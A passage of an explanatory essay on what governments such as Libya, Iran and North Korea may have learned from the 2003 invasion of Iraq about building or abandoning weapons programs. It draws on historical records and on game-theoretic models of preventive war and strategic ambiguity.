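# What other states learned from the 2003 invasion of Iraq about building or abandoning weapons programs

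## What Iraq had in 2003 and what other governments saw

On 20 March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq. Their leaders had argued for months that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president since 1979, held chemical and biological weapons and was working toward a nuclear one. These three kinds of weapon are together called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Saddam had no stocks of any of them. Also in 2003, North Korea left the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, Iran halted its secret weapons work, and Libya announced that it would give up its programs. Officials and scholars have read each of these moves as a response to Iraq, but they have drawn opposite conclusions. Some think the invasion scared governments into disarming, while others think it taught them to get a nuclear weapon before the United States could invade.

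### Some terms

A nuclear bomb needs a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making that material is the hard part. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share to a few percent for power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, and most of the effort goes into the early stages. In 2011 Iran had nearly 5,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to five percent and 74 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. Inter Press Service reported in *IRAN* (2011) that this would be enough for several bombs if Iran enriched it further. Analysts use the term "hedging" when a government stops at such a point and keeps the option of building a bomb.

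Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They may run reactors and enrich uranium for civilian use if they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They may also leave the treaty on three months' notice. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea had all joined. Inspectors can discover that material is missing, but they cannot stop a government from taking it, and before 1991 they seldom looked at sites the government had not declared.

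A preemptive strike answers an attack that is about to come, while a preventive strike targets a threat that may arise later. The Bush administration blurred the two in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, described as the conceptual basis of the Iraq war. The invasion was preventive. A preventive attacker relies on a forecast of what another state is building, so it may mistakenly attack a state that has no such program. American forecasts had often been wrong in both directions. Reiter notes that in July 1949 the CIA did not expect a Soviet bomb before mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

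### What Iraq built and how it ended

Iraq once had a real nuclear weapons program. Saddam ordered his scientists to explore a nuclear weapon after he took power, and he moved the program underground after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Pauly (2025) traces the program's later progress in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion*. Iraqi scientists separated uranium isotopes electromagnetically in January 1986, and by 1987 they had a special group for building the bomb itself. In August 1990 Saddam invaded Kuwait, and his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programs, ordered a crash effort to finish a bomb in six months. Iraq planned to use highly enriched uranium already under IAEA safeguards, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

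Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who has studied the Iraqi records, thinks Saddam would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if he had stayed out of Kuwait. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she also describes a chaotic program whose scientists hid their delays from Saddam. Iraq belonged to the NPT the whole time, and Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the IAEA, compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold."

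The chemical and biological programs had gone further. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980–88 war and later admitted filling 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council then made disarmament a condition for lifting sanctions. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up all weapons of mass destruction and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and to admit inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM. Saddam gave up most of what the Council wanted, but he gave up much of it in secret.

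The fullest account of what happened to the weapons comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the team that the United States and its allies sent to search the country after the invasion. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the accompanying volumes, the Survey Group dated the end of each program:

- Saddam ended the nuclear program in 1991, and the searchers found no concerted effort to restart it.
- Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and, on all credible evidence, did not resume production. Searchers found only a few old, abandoned munitions.
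- Iraq destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 but kept expanding Al Hakam, its main production site, until 1994. It gave up the program in late 1995 and destroyed the plant under UN supervision in 1996.

Iraq did have an active missile program. By 2003 it had built 76 Al Samud II missiles, one of which had flown 183 kilometers in a test, and its engineers had drawn up designs for missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometers. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq could probably have made mustard gas in quantity within three to six months of deciding to.

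It also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild his WMD once sanctions ended. The evidence for this is weaker than for the dates. Iraq had no written plan and no planning staff. Saddam's lieutenants inferred the goal from their long acquaintance with him and his occasional remarks, and they told this to interrogators while facing possible prosecution. Still, several members of his inner circle assumed he would restart the nuclear program once sanctions ended. Iraq in 2003 is best described as a state with no WMD and no program to make them, under a ruler who probably hoped to have them again. The invasion therefore counts as a mistaken strike.

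### Why Saddam could not prove it

In spring 1991 Kamil persuaded Saddam to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Iraqi officials then destroyed most of the undeclared weapons, along with the records that could have confirmed the destruction. The CIA concluded in a 2004 review, which Pauly quotes, that Baghdad therefore had no convincing proof to offer when it later wanted to. At the Rashdiya centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and put up an exact replica free of uranium traces. After his capture, Saddam acknowledged to the FBI that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake, according to the interview records that Battle (2009) published in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*.

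Because Iraq's first declarations were false, every new admission showed that it had lied before and made relief from sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) is named for this problem. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials, who feared he might punish them for disclosing too much, even when he had ordered them to disclose.

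This dilemma was evident in August 1995, when Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors and American intelligence what he knew. Saddam's officials, unsure how much he knew, packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to tell the truth while saving face. At the time, however, the boxes and Kamil's testimony revealed biological weapons work on a scale that the UN had not suspected, and Western analysts concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

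Pauly argues that this account blames Baghdad too much. A threat works only if it comes with a credible assurance that compliance will spare the threatened state the punishment. Iraq had no such assurance. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its WMD obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam official policy. Saddam told his ministers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In a recorded meeting shortly before he stopped cooperating that year, he assured his colleagues that Iraq was hiding nothing: "We have nothing; not even one screw."

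Many accounts, including the Survey Group's, add that Saddam was bluffing and that the bluff was meant for Iran. Newspaper reports of his FBI interviews agree. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*, he said that UN inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage. The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest* quotes the interrogator's note that Iran was "the major factor" in his refusal to readmit the inspectors. Pauly found no new evidence for the bluff in the captured records. The case for it rests mostly on what prisoners said after the war, and two of them also said that Saddam never spoke of deception or bluffing as a policy. Fear of Iran may well have helped keep inspectors out between 1998 and 2002, but it does not explain the final months, when Iraq declared to the whole world, including Iran, that it had no such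 weapons.

Even then, Iraq looked as if it was hiding banned weapons. Security officers hid papers about Saddam's family and about prisoners, and the minister in charge of the arms industry told his directors to conceal illegal purchases of conventional weapons. After January 2002 the army moved equipment more often to protect it from cruise missiles, and Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz later said that the responsible committee never thought this would seem suspicious. Saddam had also hinted to his generals that he had "something in his hand." The Survey Group found that they were surprised and morale fell when he told them in December 2002 that he had no WMD. A well-placed spy in the army could therefore have reported hidden weapons in good faith.

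### The events of 2002 and 2003

The dates matter because people often compress these two years into one story in which Iraq fell and other states reacted.

| Date | Iraq and the United States | North Korea, Iran and Libya |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2002 | President George W. Bush names Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil" | |
| August 2002 | | An exile group reveals Iran's enrichment site at Natanz |
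| September 2002 | Bush tells the UN that Iraq must comply or face action | |
| October 2002 | Congress authorizes force against Iraq | American officials accuse North Korea of a secret enrichment program |
| November 2002 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 1441 (8 November); inspections resume (27 November) | |
| December 2002 | Iraq declares that it has no WMD | North Korea announces the restart of its reactor and expels IAEA inspectors |
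| 10 January 2003 | | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT |
| February 2003 | | ElBaradei visits Natanz |
| March 2003 | ElBaradei reports no sign of a revived nuclear program (7 March); the invasion begins (20 March) | Libya opens secret talks with Britain and the United States |
| April 2003 | Baghdad falls (9 April) | North Korea tells American officials that it has nuclear weapons |
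| October 2003 | The Survey Group reports that it has found no weapons | Iran agrees to suspend enrichment (21 October) and, by a later American estimate, halts its weapons work that autumn; Western governments stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya |
| December 2003 | American troops capture Saddam (13 December) | Iran signs an agreement for wider inspections (18 December); Libya renounces its WMD programs (19 December) |

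North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty about ten weeks before the invasion, so its leaders may have been reacting to the threat of war against Iraq, but not to the war itself.

None of the three governments could have been sure in March 2003 that Iraq had nothing, but they had grounds to suspect it. UN inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites since November without finding hidden stocks. A document in the Acronym Institute's collection records that the IAEA had already accounted for all the nuclear material that mattered to Iraq's old weapons program and had removed what was usable in a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that until 2002 even the American agencies had a generally accurate picture of the nuclear program, though they overestimated the chemical and biological weapons.

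Confirmation that Iraq was unarmed came slowly. In September 2003 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Iraqi scientists, by then working under the occupation, had told the press in Vienna that the nuclear program had been dead for over a decade. The Survey Group's first head, David Kay, gave his interim findings in October, and his successor, Charles Duelfer, published the full report on 30 September 2004. The presidential WMD Commission told Bush only after that that his intelligence professionals had believed their own findings but "were simply wrong." Anyone who argues that Libya or Iran learned in 2003 from an attack on an unarmed state therefore has to show that the country's leaders already believed Iraq was unarmed.

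### One war, several warnings

The lesson a government drew from the war depended on why it thought the United States had invaded. Historians also disagree about the reason. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, sorts them into a security school, which holds that the aim was to protect the United States from Iraqi WMD and their possible link to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it was to preserve and extend American dominance. Contributors to the political science blog Duck of Minerva make a simple version of the security argument, that the main motive was to stop a suspected Iraqi nuclear program before it shifted the balance of power. A foreign leader who agreed would conclude that seeking weapons invites attack, and would have reason to stop and to show others that he had stopped.

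The same facts also support the opposite advice, that a government in Iraq's position should build nuclear weapons quickly. The United States invaded Iraq, which had no bomb, and negotiated with North Korea, which claimed to have one. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the United States might not have been able to invade if Saddam had had nuclear weapons.

A third possible warning is that a ruler who opens his sites to inspectors weakens himself and gains nothing. Saddam had long believed that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers, but he readmitted them in November 2002. On 1 March 2003, at their direction, Iraq began to destroy its Al Samud II missiles, and the invasion came nineteen days later. Inspections did not cause the war, and the UN inspectors were asking for more time when it began, but a suspicious ruler could easily draw that conclusion.

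The most pessimistic interpretation is that Iraq could not have prevented the invasion. In February 2003 Husam Amin, Iraq's chief liaison with the inspectors, told Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspection team, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen." Pauly largely agrees, citing Bush's private remark in March that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country. He concedes that his theory, in which a state without assurances should defy its opponents, does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors back in. Saddam understood the situation less clearly than his officials did. By January he thought military action was inevitable, but Aziz recalled that a few weeks before the attack Saddam still expected an air campaign without ground troops.

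### Three tests for a lesson

The invasion of Iraq can be interpreted in so many ways that almost any later event can pass for an effect of it. Disarming can be attributed to fear, and arming to the wish for a deterrent. Showing that a state learned a third-party lesson, meaning that it changed its conduct because of what it saw happen to another state, requires stronger evidence than a plausible motive.

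The easiest thing to check is whether the conduct changed after the event that supposedly changed it. The claim has to name the event, because the "axis of evil" speech, the military buildup, the fall of Baghdad and the failure to find weapons were as much as two years apart and could teach different lessons.

Private evidence of motive matters as well as public evidence, because governments cite Iraq in public for their own purposes, to justify a bomb or to claim credit for another country's disarmament. Private records can show how leaders actually reasoned about other countries. On one captured tape, Saddam tells his ministers that a nuclear-armed Korea would open the way for others in Asia to build their own weapons. But historians have that tape because an invading army seized the archive, and they have no records as complete for the leaders of Libya, Iran or North Korea. An early study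 for the American National Defense University, republished by the Washington Institute, called the calculations behind the Libyan and Iranian decisions "murky."

The hardest question is whether other causes would have produced the change anyway, and Iraq's own history shows the difficulty. Saddam put more effort into the nuclear program after the Osirak raid, which suggests that the raid was the cause, but his vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, told the Survey Group that a later acceleration came from worry about Iran's nuclear work. Both explanations may be true. In 2003 Iran was also dealing with the exposure of Natanz, and Libya with sanctions and an intercepted shipment. Each of these pressures might have moved the government concerned without the invasion of Iraq.

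## How a mistaken strike changes the choice to build or abstain

The threat of attack deters a state from building weapons only if building them makes an attack more likely than abstaining does. A government that expects the United States to attack either way has no reason to give up its weapons, however much it fears an attack. Writing this argument as an inequality makes it exact and helps to show what a government would have to learn from Iraq for the invasion to change its choice.

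### The choice as an inequality

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a secret weapons program. Let q_build be the chance that another state attacks if it does, q_abstain the chance if it does not, and L the loss it would suffer in an attack. B stands for the program's other benefits, such as prestige and bargaining power, minus its cost. B leaves out the protection that a finished weapon gives, because that protection already appears as a lower chance of attack. The government builds if

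B > (q_build − q_abstain) × L

The right-hand side is the penalty for building. It depends on the difference between the two chances, so a threat that raises both equally does not increase it.

A builder's risk changes as the work goes on. It is vulnerable until it has a weapon, and afterward others have good reason to leave it alone. Let s be the chance of finishing unseen, d the chance of attack if an opponent discovers the program, and a the chance of attack once the state is armed. Then

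q_build = (1 − s)d + sa

The numbers in the table are illustrative and are not estimates of any real government's position. In every row B = 15, L = 100 and a = 0.02.

| Case | s | d | q_abstain | q_build | Penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any mistaken strike | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.308 | 25.8 | Abstain |
| Abstaining becomes riskier | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.308 | 10.8 | Build |
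| Hiding becomes easier | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.164 | 11.4 | Build |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.164 | −3.6 | Build |
| Abstaining becomes riskier and the attacker shows resolve | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.458 | 25.8 | Abstain |

This government starts to build once either q_abstain passes 0.158 or s passes 0.625, with everything else unchanged. A mistaken strike could raise both. An attack on a state that had no program suggests that having none is poor protection, which raises q_abstain. It also suggests that the attacker's intelligence services cannot tell whether a state has a program, so a government might conclude that it could finish one unseen, which would raise s. If both changes are large enough, the penalty turns negative, as in the fourth row, and the government is safer building than abstaining, even if it places no value on prestige.

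The opposing effect is that a strike shows resolve. A government that had doubted whether the United States would go to war over a weapons program would doubt it less after March 2003, and d would rise. The penalty for building grows overall if

(1 − s) × (rise in d) > (rise in q_abstain)

The factor (1 − s) appears because only builders whose programs are discovered face the higher d. With s at 0.4 and q_abstain up from 0.05 to 0.20, d must rise from 0.50 to 0.75 to restore the old penalty. But the old penalty was well above B, so d has to exceed only 0.57 to keep this government from building, even though deterrence is then weaker than before. With s at 0.7, even if discovery always led to an attack, the penalty would recover only to 11.4, and the government would build. A show of resolve therefore has the most effect on programs that are easy to detect and little effect on those that are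 easy to hide.

An attacker can seldom raise d alone. The steps that make a threat more credible and severe also undermine the assurance that has to accompany it, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book. Troops on the border are evidence that the attacker will carry out its threat, but also that it may have already decided to attack. By Pauly's count, strong states succeed in only about a third of their attempts at coercion, and he blames many of the failures on this problem. Scholars long concentrated on threats, and *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) noted that the credibility of assurances had only recently begun to get the attention it deserves.

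### What punishing the innocent does to deterrence

Economists who study crime use the same inequality. A court can make two kinds of error: it can acquit the guilty (a false negative) or convict the innocent (a false positive). Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, sets out the standard result with a driver who must choose between speeding and keeping to the limit. The net expected sanction for speeding is

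(1 − chance of a false negative − chance of a false positive) × sanction

A builder who escapes attack (a false negative) and a mistaken strike (a false positive) each reduce the penalty for building a weapons program by the same amount.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this in a laboratory in Milan. Each of 48 students had 10 euros and could take another 10 from a stranger, at the risk of a 10-euro fine. When the experimenters fined every thief and nobody else, stealing brought no net gain, but 29.2 percent stole anyway. The share rose to 81.3 percent when half the thieves escaped the fine, and to 86.5 percent when every thief was fined but so were half the honest students. In a second study with 144 students, who each decided once, these last two shares were 75.0 and 91.7 percent. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to risk aversion,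 since a fine hurts more if one has not taken the extra 10 euros first. The students knew the exact odds and had little at stake, so the experiment supports the logic of the inequality but doesn't show how a head of government would weigh an invasion.

Lando thinks the standard result, that mistaken punishment weakens deterrence, holds only for some errors. If a court may misread a driver's speed, he has less reason to obey the limit, because he could be punished without having had the benefit of speeding. But a person can be wrongly convicted of someone else's robbery whether or not he robs a bank himself, so that risk does not affect his choice. Garoupa and Rizzolli replied in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence in general, and Lando and Mungan (2018) challenged the standard view again in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*.

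The distinction matters for Iraq because many people think the United States attacked Saddam's government out of hostility and would have done so whatever it was building. A risk of that kind can affect the choice to build, because a nuclear weapon gives a state some protection from hostile powers. Lando's reasoning implies that it should not, but a robber gains no such protection against being blamed for other people's crimes. Suppose hostility adds 0.15 to the chance of attack on any unarmed state, whether or not it is building, and nothing to the chance of attack on an armed one. The penalty for building then falls by s × 0.15 × L. With s at 0.4, it drops from 25.8 to 19.8, and the government in the table still abstains. With s at 0.7, it drops from 11.4 to 0.9. A general fear of American hostility therefore encourages building mainly among governments that think they can finish.

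Isaac Ehrlich, whom Rizzolli and Stanca cite, observed in 1982 that people who do not know the truth may take a wrongful conviction for a rightful one and so be deterred by it. A foreign leader who believed in April 2003 that Iraq had WMD would have seen a guilty state punished and raised his estimate of d. If he later learned that Iraq had been unarmed, he would have had reason to raise his estimate of q_abstain instead. The same war could deter weapons programs for a year or two and encourage them afterward.

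A state also has more than two options. Just as a driver who fears a faulty speed gauge can drive well below the limit, a government that fears a mistaken strike can do more than abstain. It can close a civilian enrichment plant or invite extra inspections to look less like a builder. Lando reports that this overcompliance is more likely when errors are moderate and people can influence how the authorities see them. If measurements are so poor that caution no longer helps, people may stop being cautious. Iraq's neighbors could have concluded from a war that cut the inspections short either that extra caution would help them or that it would not.

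### Why a rational attacker may hit a state with no program

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that a mistaken strike can happen even when both governments reason well. Some analysts instead attribute the invasion of Iraq to misjudgment or deceit, because any government would prefer not to lose lives and money attacking a state that has no weapons program.

In their model, a target decides whether to pay for new military capabilities, which take time to arrive, and a deterrer decides whether to attack before they do. If the deterrer can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because its threat to attack as soon as work begins is credible and the target does not waste its money. War becomes possible when the deterrer may miss the investment. The target is then tempted to build in the hope of finishing a weapon undetected, and the deterrer, knowing this, may attack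 without conclusive evidence. In the model, war becomes more likely as the deterrer's information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the cost of fighting.

The political scientist William Spaniel reduced the argument to a game in which a state decides whether to build weapons and an attacker, unable to see that choice, decides at the same time whether to strike. If the attacker were sure the state was building, it would strike, but a state sure of a strike would not pay for a program that the strike would destroy. If the attacker were sure the state was not building, it would hold back to avoid a war, but then the state could build safely. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. In equilibrium, each side must choose unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

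Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker loses 20 if it strikes and 100 if it fails to stop a weapon. It is indifferent between striking and holding back when the state builds 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that the state gives up 20 to run a program and gains 50 if the weapon survives. It is indifferent between building and abstaining when the attacker strikes 60 percent of the time, because a 40 percent chance of gaining 50 equals the 20 it gives up. The attacker then strikes a builder 12 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.2) and a state with no program 48 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8), so four strikes in five are mistaken. If the attacker loses only 10 by striking, the state is more reluctant to build and does so just 10 percent of the time, so nine strikes in ten are mistaken.

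An attacker that cannot tell whether a state is building weapons strikes builders and abstainers equally often. The expected damage from a strike is then the same whether the state builds or abstains, so it does not affect the choice. Only the prospect of wasting money on a weapons program deters the state from building. The penalty for building therefore depends on the attacker's information as much as on its strength.

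Governments do not make decisions about war and peace at random. But if an attacker does not know how costly a weapons program would be for a state, it cannot predict whether the state will build one, and the result is the same as if the state had chosen at random. Game Theory 101's *The Iraq War*, a summary of one of Spaniel's lectures, notes that this explanation requires the United States to have lacked adequate intelligence on Iraq.

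In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), an exchange with the political scientist David Lake, Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the invasion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 lowered American leaders' trust that their agencies would detect a threat in time, and made an Iraqi bomb seem more dangerous, since Saddam might pass it to terrorists. The 1991 war suggested that beating Iraq would be easy. North Korea's weapons program was further along, but North Korea could do terrible damage to American allies with conventional weapons. Iraq stood out as a target because information was weak, the stakes were high and victory looked easy.

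Spaniel accepts the logic but thinks it does not explain this war. A worried state can also persuade a potential builder to abstain by offering roughly what the builder could extract once armed, minus what the builder saves by not building. Inspections let the worried state offer less, because they close the most convenient sites and so make a secret program more expensive. By mid-February 2003, with about 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, Saddam had good reason to believe the threat of invasion, and Hans Blix later described Iraqi officials as "almost frantic" to supply material. Spaniel argues that if doubt about weapons had been the obstacle, Washington should have negotiated then, but the Bush administration ignored the opening.

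Debs and Monteiro answered that Blix's reports to the UN at the time were ambiguous and that he wrote his memoir with hindsight. They add that even if the United States had known that Iraq had nothing in March 2003, it could not have been sure of detecting a later attempt. They also prefer the term "mistaken" war to Spaniel's "accidental" war, since nobody attacks by accident.

The reply about future attempts rescues the model, but if fear of what Iraq might do later was enough for war, Iraq could not have saved itself by proving what it had at the time. A foreign government that accepted Spaniel's reading would reach an equally bleak conclusion for a different reason. Other states can learn from the war that openness lowers q_abstain only if the war arose from doubts that inspectors could have settled in a few more months. That explanation is hard to sustain for the last weeks before the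 invasion, because Bush said privately that troops would go in even if Saddam left, but it may fit 2002 better.

### Why an unarmed state may refuse to prove it

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show why a state without weapons may not want to reveal that it has none. Their model has a big power, which has advanced weapons, and a small power, which starts without them.

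The big power's leader privately knows how much he would gain from an attack. A dove would not attack an unarmed state, a hawk attacks even if the small power is probably armed, and an opportunist attacks only if he thinks it is weak. The small power has a secret too. It is probably "normal," but it may be what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy," meaning that it might share weapons with terrorists. The game then runs in order:

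1. The big power may send a message, which costs nothing and binds it to nothing.
2. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail.
3. The small power learns the result and decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes.
4. The big power decides whether to attack.

In one equilibrium, the big power always learns whether the small power is armed. An unarmed small power then faces attack from opportunists as well as hawks, so it always tries to arm. The big power would be better off if it could credibly promise to spare a state that inspectors found unarmed, but an opportunist would break that promise.

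In another equilibrium the small power never admits inspectors. If unarmed, it refuses because the truth would invite opportunists. If armed, it refuses because the big power would take a display of weapons as a sign that it was crazy. Doubt deters some opportunists, so a normal small power does not always need a program. Whether it pays for one depends on how likely attack remains. It is indifferent when

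chance of attack = cost of the program ÷ (chance of success × value of the weapon in a war)

Suppose a program costs 2, succeeds half the time and yields a weapon worth 10 to a state under attack. The normal small power then builds if the chance of attack is above 40 percent and abstains if it is below. A mistaken invasion may convince small states that the big power is a hawk. If attack is likely despite doubt about whether a state is armed, bluffing is no longer a substitute for real weapons.

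In another equilibrium of the model, opportunists who want information send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, and the small power responds by trying to arm. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, because neither needs to know what the small power has and both want it to stay unarmed. That message, even from a real dove, reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough among those who send it. In the example, hawks must make up less than 40 percent of hawks and doves together.

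Baliga and Sjöström limit their result to programs cheap enough that the small power would arm if it could not hide whether it had weapons. When a program is too expensive for that, the usual argument for inspections is right, and ambiguity does not benefit the big power. Ambiguity can also hurt a small power that is armed, because some opportunists will attack it when they would have held back had they known about its weapons. The model treats a program as a single step, although Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that a state partway through a real program may be especially exposed.

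Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam as an example, drawing on a 2006 account in which he refused to remove all doubt about his weapons for fear of encouraging his enemies. The captured records add little to that account. Iraq also differed from the small power in their model because it could not settle the matter by admitting inspectors, having destroyed the papers that would have confirmed its disarmament. Their more direct example is North Korea, whose vice foreign minister described ambiguity as protection for a state that might be armed. He told visiting American scientists that a report of existing weapons might cause the United States "to act against us."

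A state with two enemies has a harder problem. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, published in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a state with one adversary that would attack if it were weak and another that would attack if it were becoming strong. In the model, ambiguity about the state's military capacity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish each adversary is and how good its intelligence is. If Saddam did bluff, he was in roughly this position, with Iran as the first adversary and the United States as the second.

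### How well the assumptions hold

All these models treat a government as a single decision-maker. Saddam's scientists hid their delays from him, so his estimate of s was probably too high. Gains and losses are also shared unevenly. An invasion that badly harms a country may kill its ruler, while the agency that runs a weapons program receives much of B.

Lake objects that the unitary model also misses what was peculiar about 2003. Saddam was addressing Iran and his own potentially rebellious population as well as Washington. The Bush administration left the cost of governing Iraq out of its plans, perhaps deliberately, because an honest estimate would have reduced public support for the war. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam had addressed several audiences for more than a decade without provoking an invasion, so this cannot explain the timing. Their argument is stronger on that point.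 Lake's objection about costs is more damaging, because the model's case for a preventive war depends on the cost of war, which the administration badly misjudged. A foreign government that blamed the invasion on one administration's errors would also have less reason to expect the next president to repeat it.

The models also assume that governments know the relevant odds. Lake says that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing WMD, which would leave no uncertainty to model. Debs and Monteiro answer with the weaker claim that officials could not rule out a program. In either case, nobody could have calculated the odds. Friedman, in *War and Chance*, observes that the most important judgments in international politics tend to be the most subjective. Assuming known odds can bias results toward war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* replaces known shifts in power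 with estimates that states keep updating, and finds that the standard models predict too much fighting.

Uncertainty also limits how much one invasion should change another government's mind. Suppose a leader puts q_abstain at 0.05, as firmly as if he had watched 20 accused but innocent states and seen one attacked. One more mistaken strike brings the record to two in 21, or 0.095, still below the 0.158 at which the government in the table begins to build. If he holds his view only as firmly as five cases would justify, the same strike raises his estimate to 0.21, and he builds. The jump to 0.20 in the table therefore describes a leader who has a weak prior opinion and thinks his country's position is much like Iraq's. A leader with powerful allies, or with artillery in range of a city the United States has promised to defend, would have reason to consider Iraq a poor guide to his own case.

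## Why Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003

Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since a coup in 1969, had no powerful ally in 2003 and no way to hurt the United States if it attacked. He led an oil-rich Arab state with a history of sponsoring terrorism and a secret nuclear program, and American aircraft had bombed one of his homes in 1986. Few rulers had more reason to compare themselves with Saddam Hussein, so Libya's government was the one the invasion of Iraq was most likely to frighten into disarming. Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs nine months after the invasion, and President Bush cited this as a result of his policy.

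### What Libya had to give up

Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished bomb. He sent his deputy to China in 1970, and Libyan envoys later asked Pakistan and India, but all three refused. Libya then bought equipment that it often could not use. *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libyan chapter of Pauly's book, describes a plant that Libya ordered from Japan in 1984 to convert uranium into forms suitable for enrichment. The parts arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and the Libyans did not put the plant together until 1998.

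Libya's nuclear program became more serious once it found a supplier willing to sell it nearly everything it needed. The supplier was A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program who ran a black market in centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that in 1995 Libya made the first deals that led to deliveries. It eventually ordered a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges for $100 million to $200 million. Accounts date this order anywhere from 1997 to early 2002. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) reports that the plant would have made enough material for several weapons a year. Khan's network also supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and drawings of a Chinese warhead.

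Most of the plant had not arrived by the end of 2003. Salama, in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*, lists what Libya did have:

- One working group of nine older centrifuges, two larger groups still under assembly, and parts for 128 more machines.
- About 4,000 casings for a more advanced centrifuge, nearly all without the rotors that do the enriching.
- 1.7 tons of uranium hexafluoride, when one bomb requires about six.
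- 23 tons of mustard gas and 3,563 empty chemical bombs.
- Five Scud-C missiles with a range of 800 kilometers, and hundreds of shorter-range Scuds.

In March 2004 American officials displayed some of Libya's centrifuge casings in Tennessee and spoke of more than 4,000 centrifuges. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, doubted that more than two of them had rotors. Libya also lacked people to run the plant. IAEA inspectors estimated that Libya was three to four years from starting enrichment and found that it had not begun work on a weapon itself. After several more years of checking, the agency had still found no sign of such work, according to a report that Dawn quoted in 2008.

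What Gaddafi believed about the program matters more for explaining his choice than its actual condition. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer describes two accounts she heard from Libyan officials in interviews in 2005 and 2006. Some said there had not been much of a program and that Libya had sold it well. But Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq Matuq, who ran the program in its last years, both said it had been five years from a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer considers that estimate unrealistic but thinks the leadership may have believed it. American intelligence agencies were at least as generous in their estimate, expecting Libya to be able to build a warhead by 2007.

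### Talks and purchases before the invasion

Gaddafi first wanted a nuclear bomb for prestige and to match Israel's. The American air strikes of April 1986, in retaliation for a Libyan-backed bombing in Berlin, gave him another motive. He said in 1990 that nobody would think of attacking Libya if it had missiles that could reach New York. A senior official told Braut-Hegghammer that the strikes had strengthened the regime's commitment to the nuclear project.

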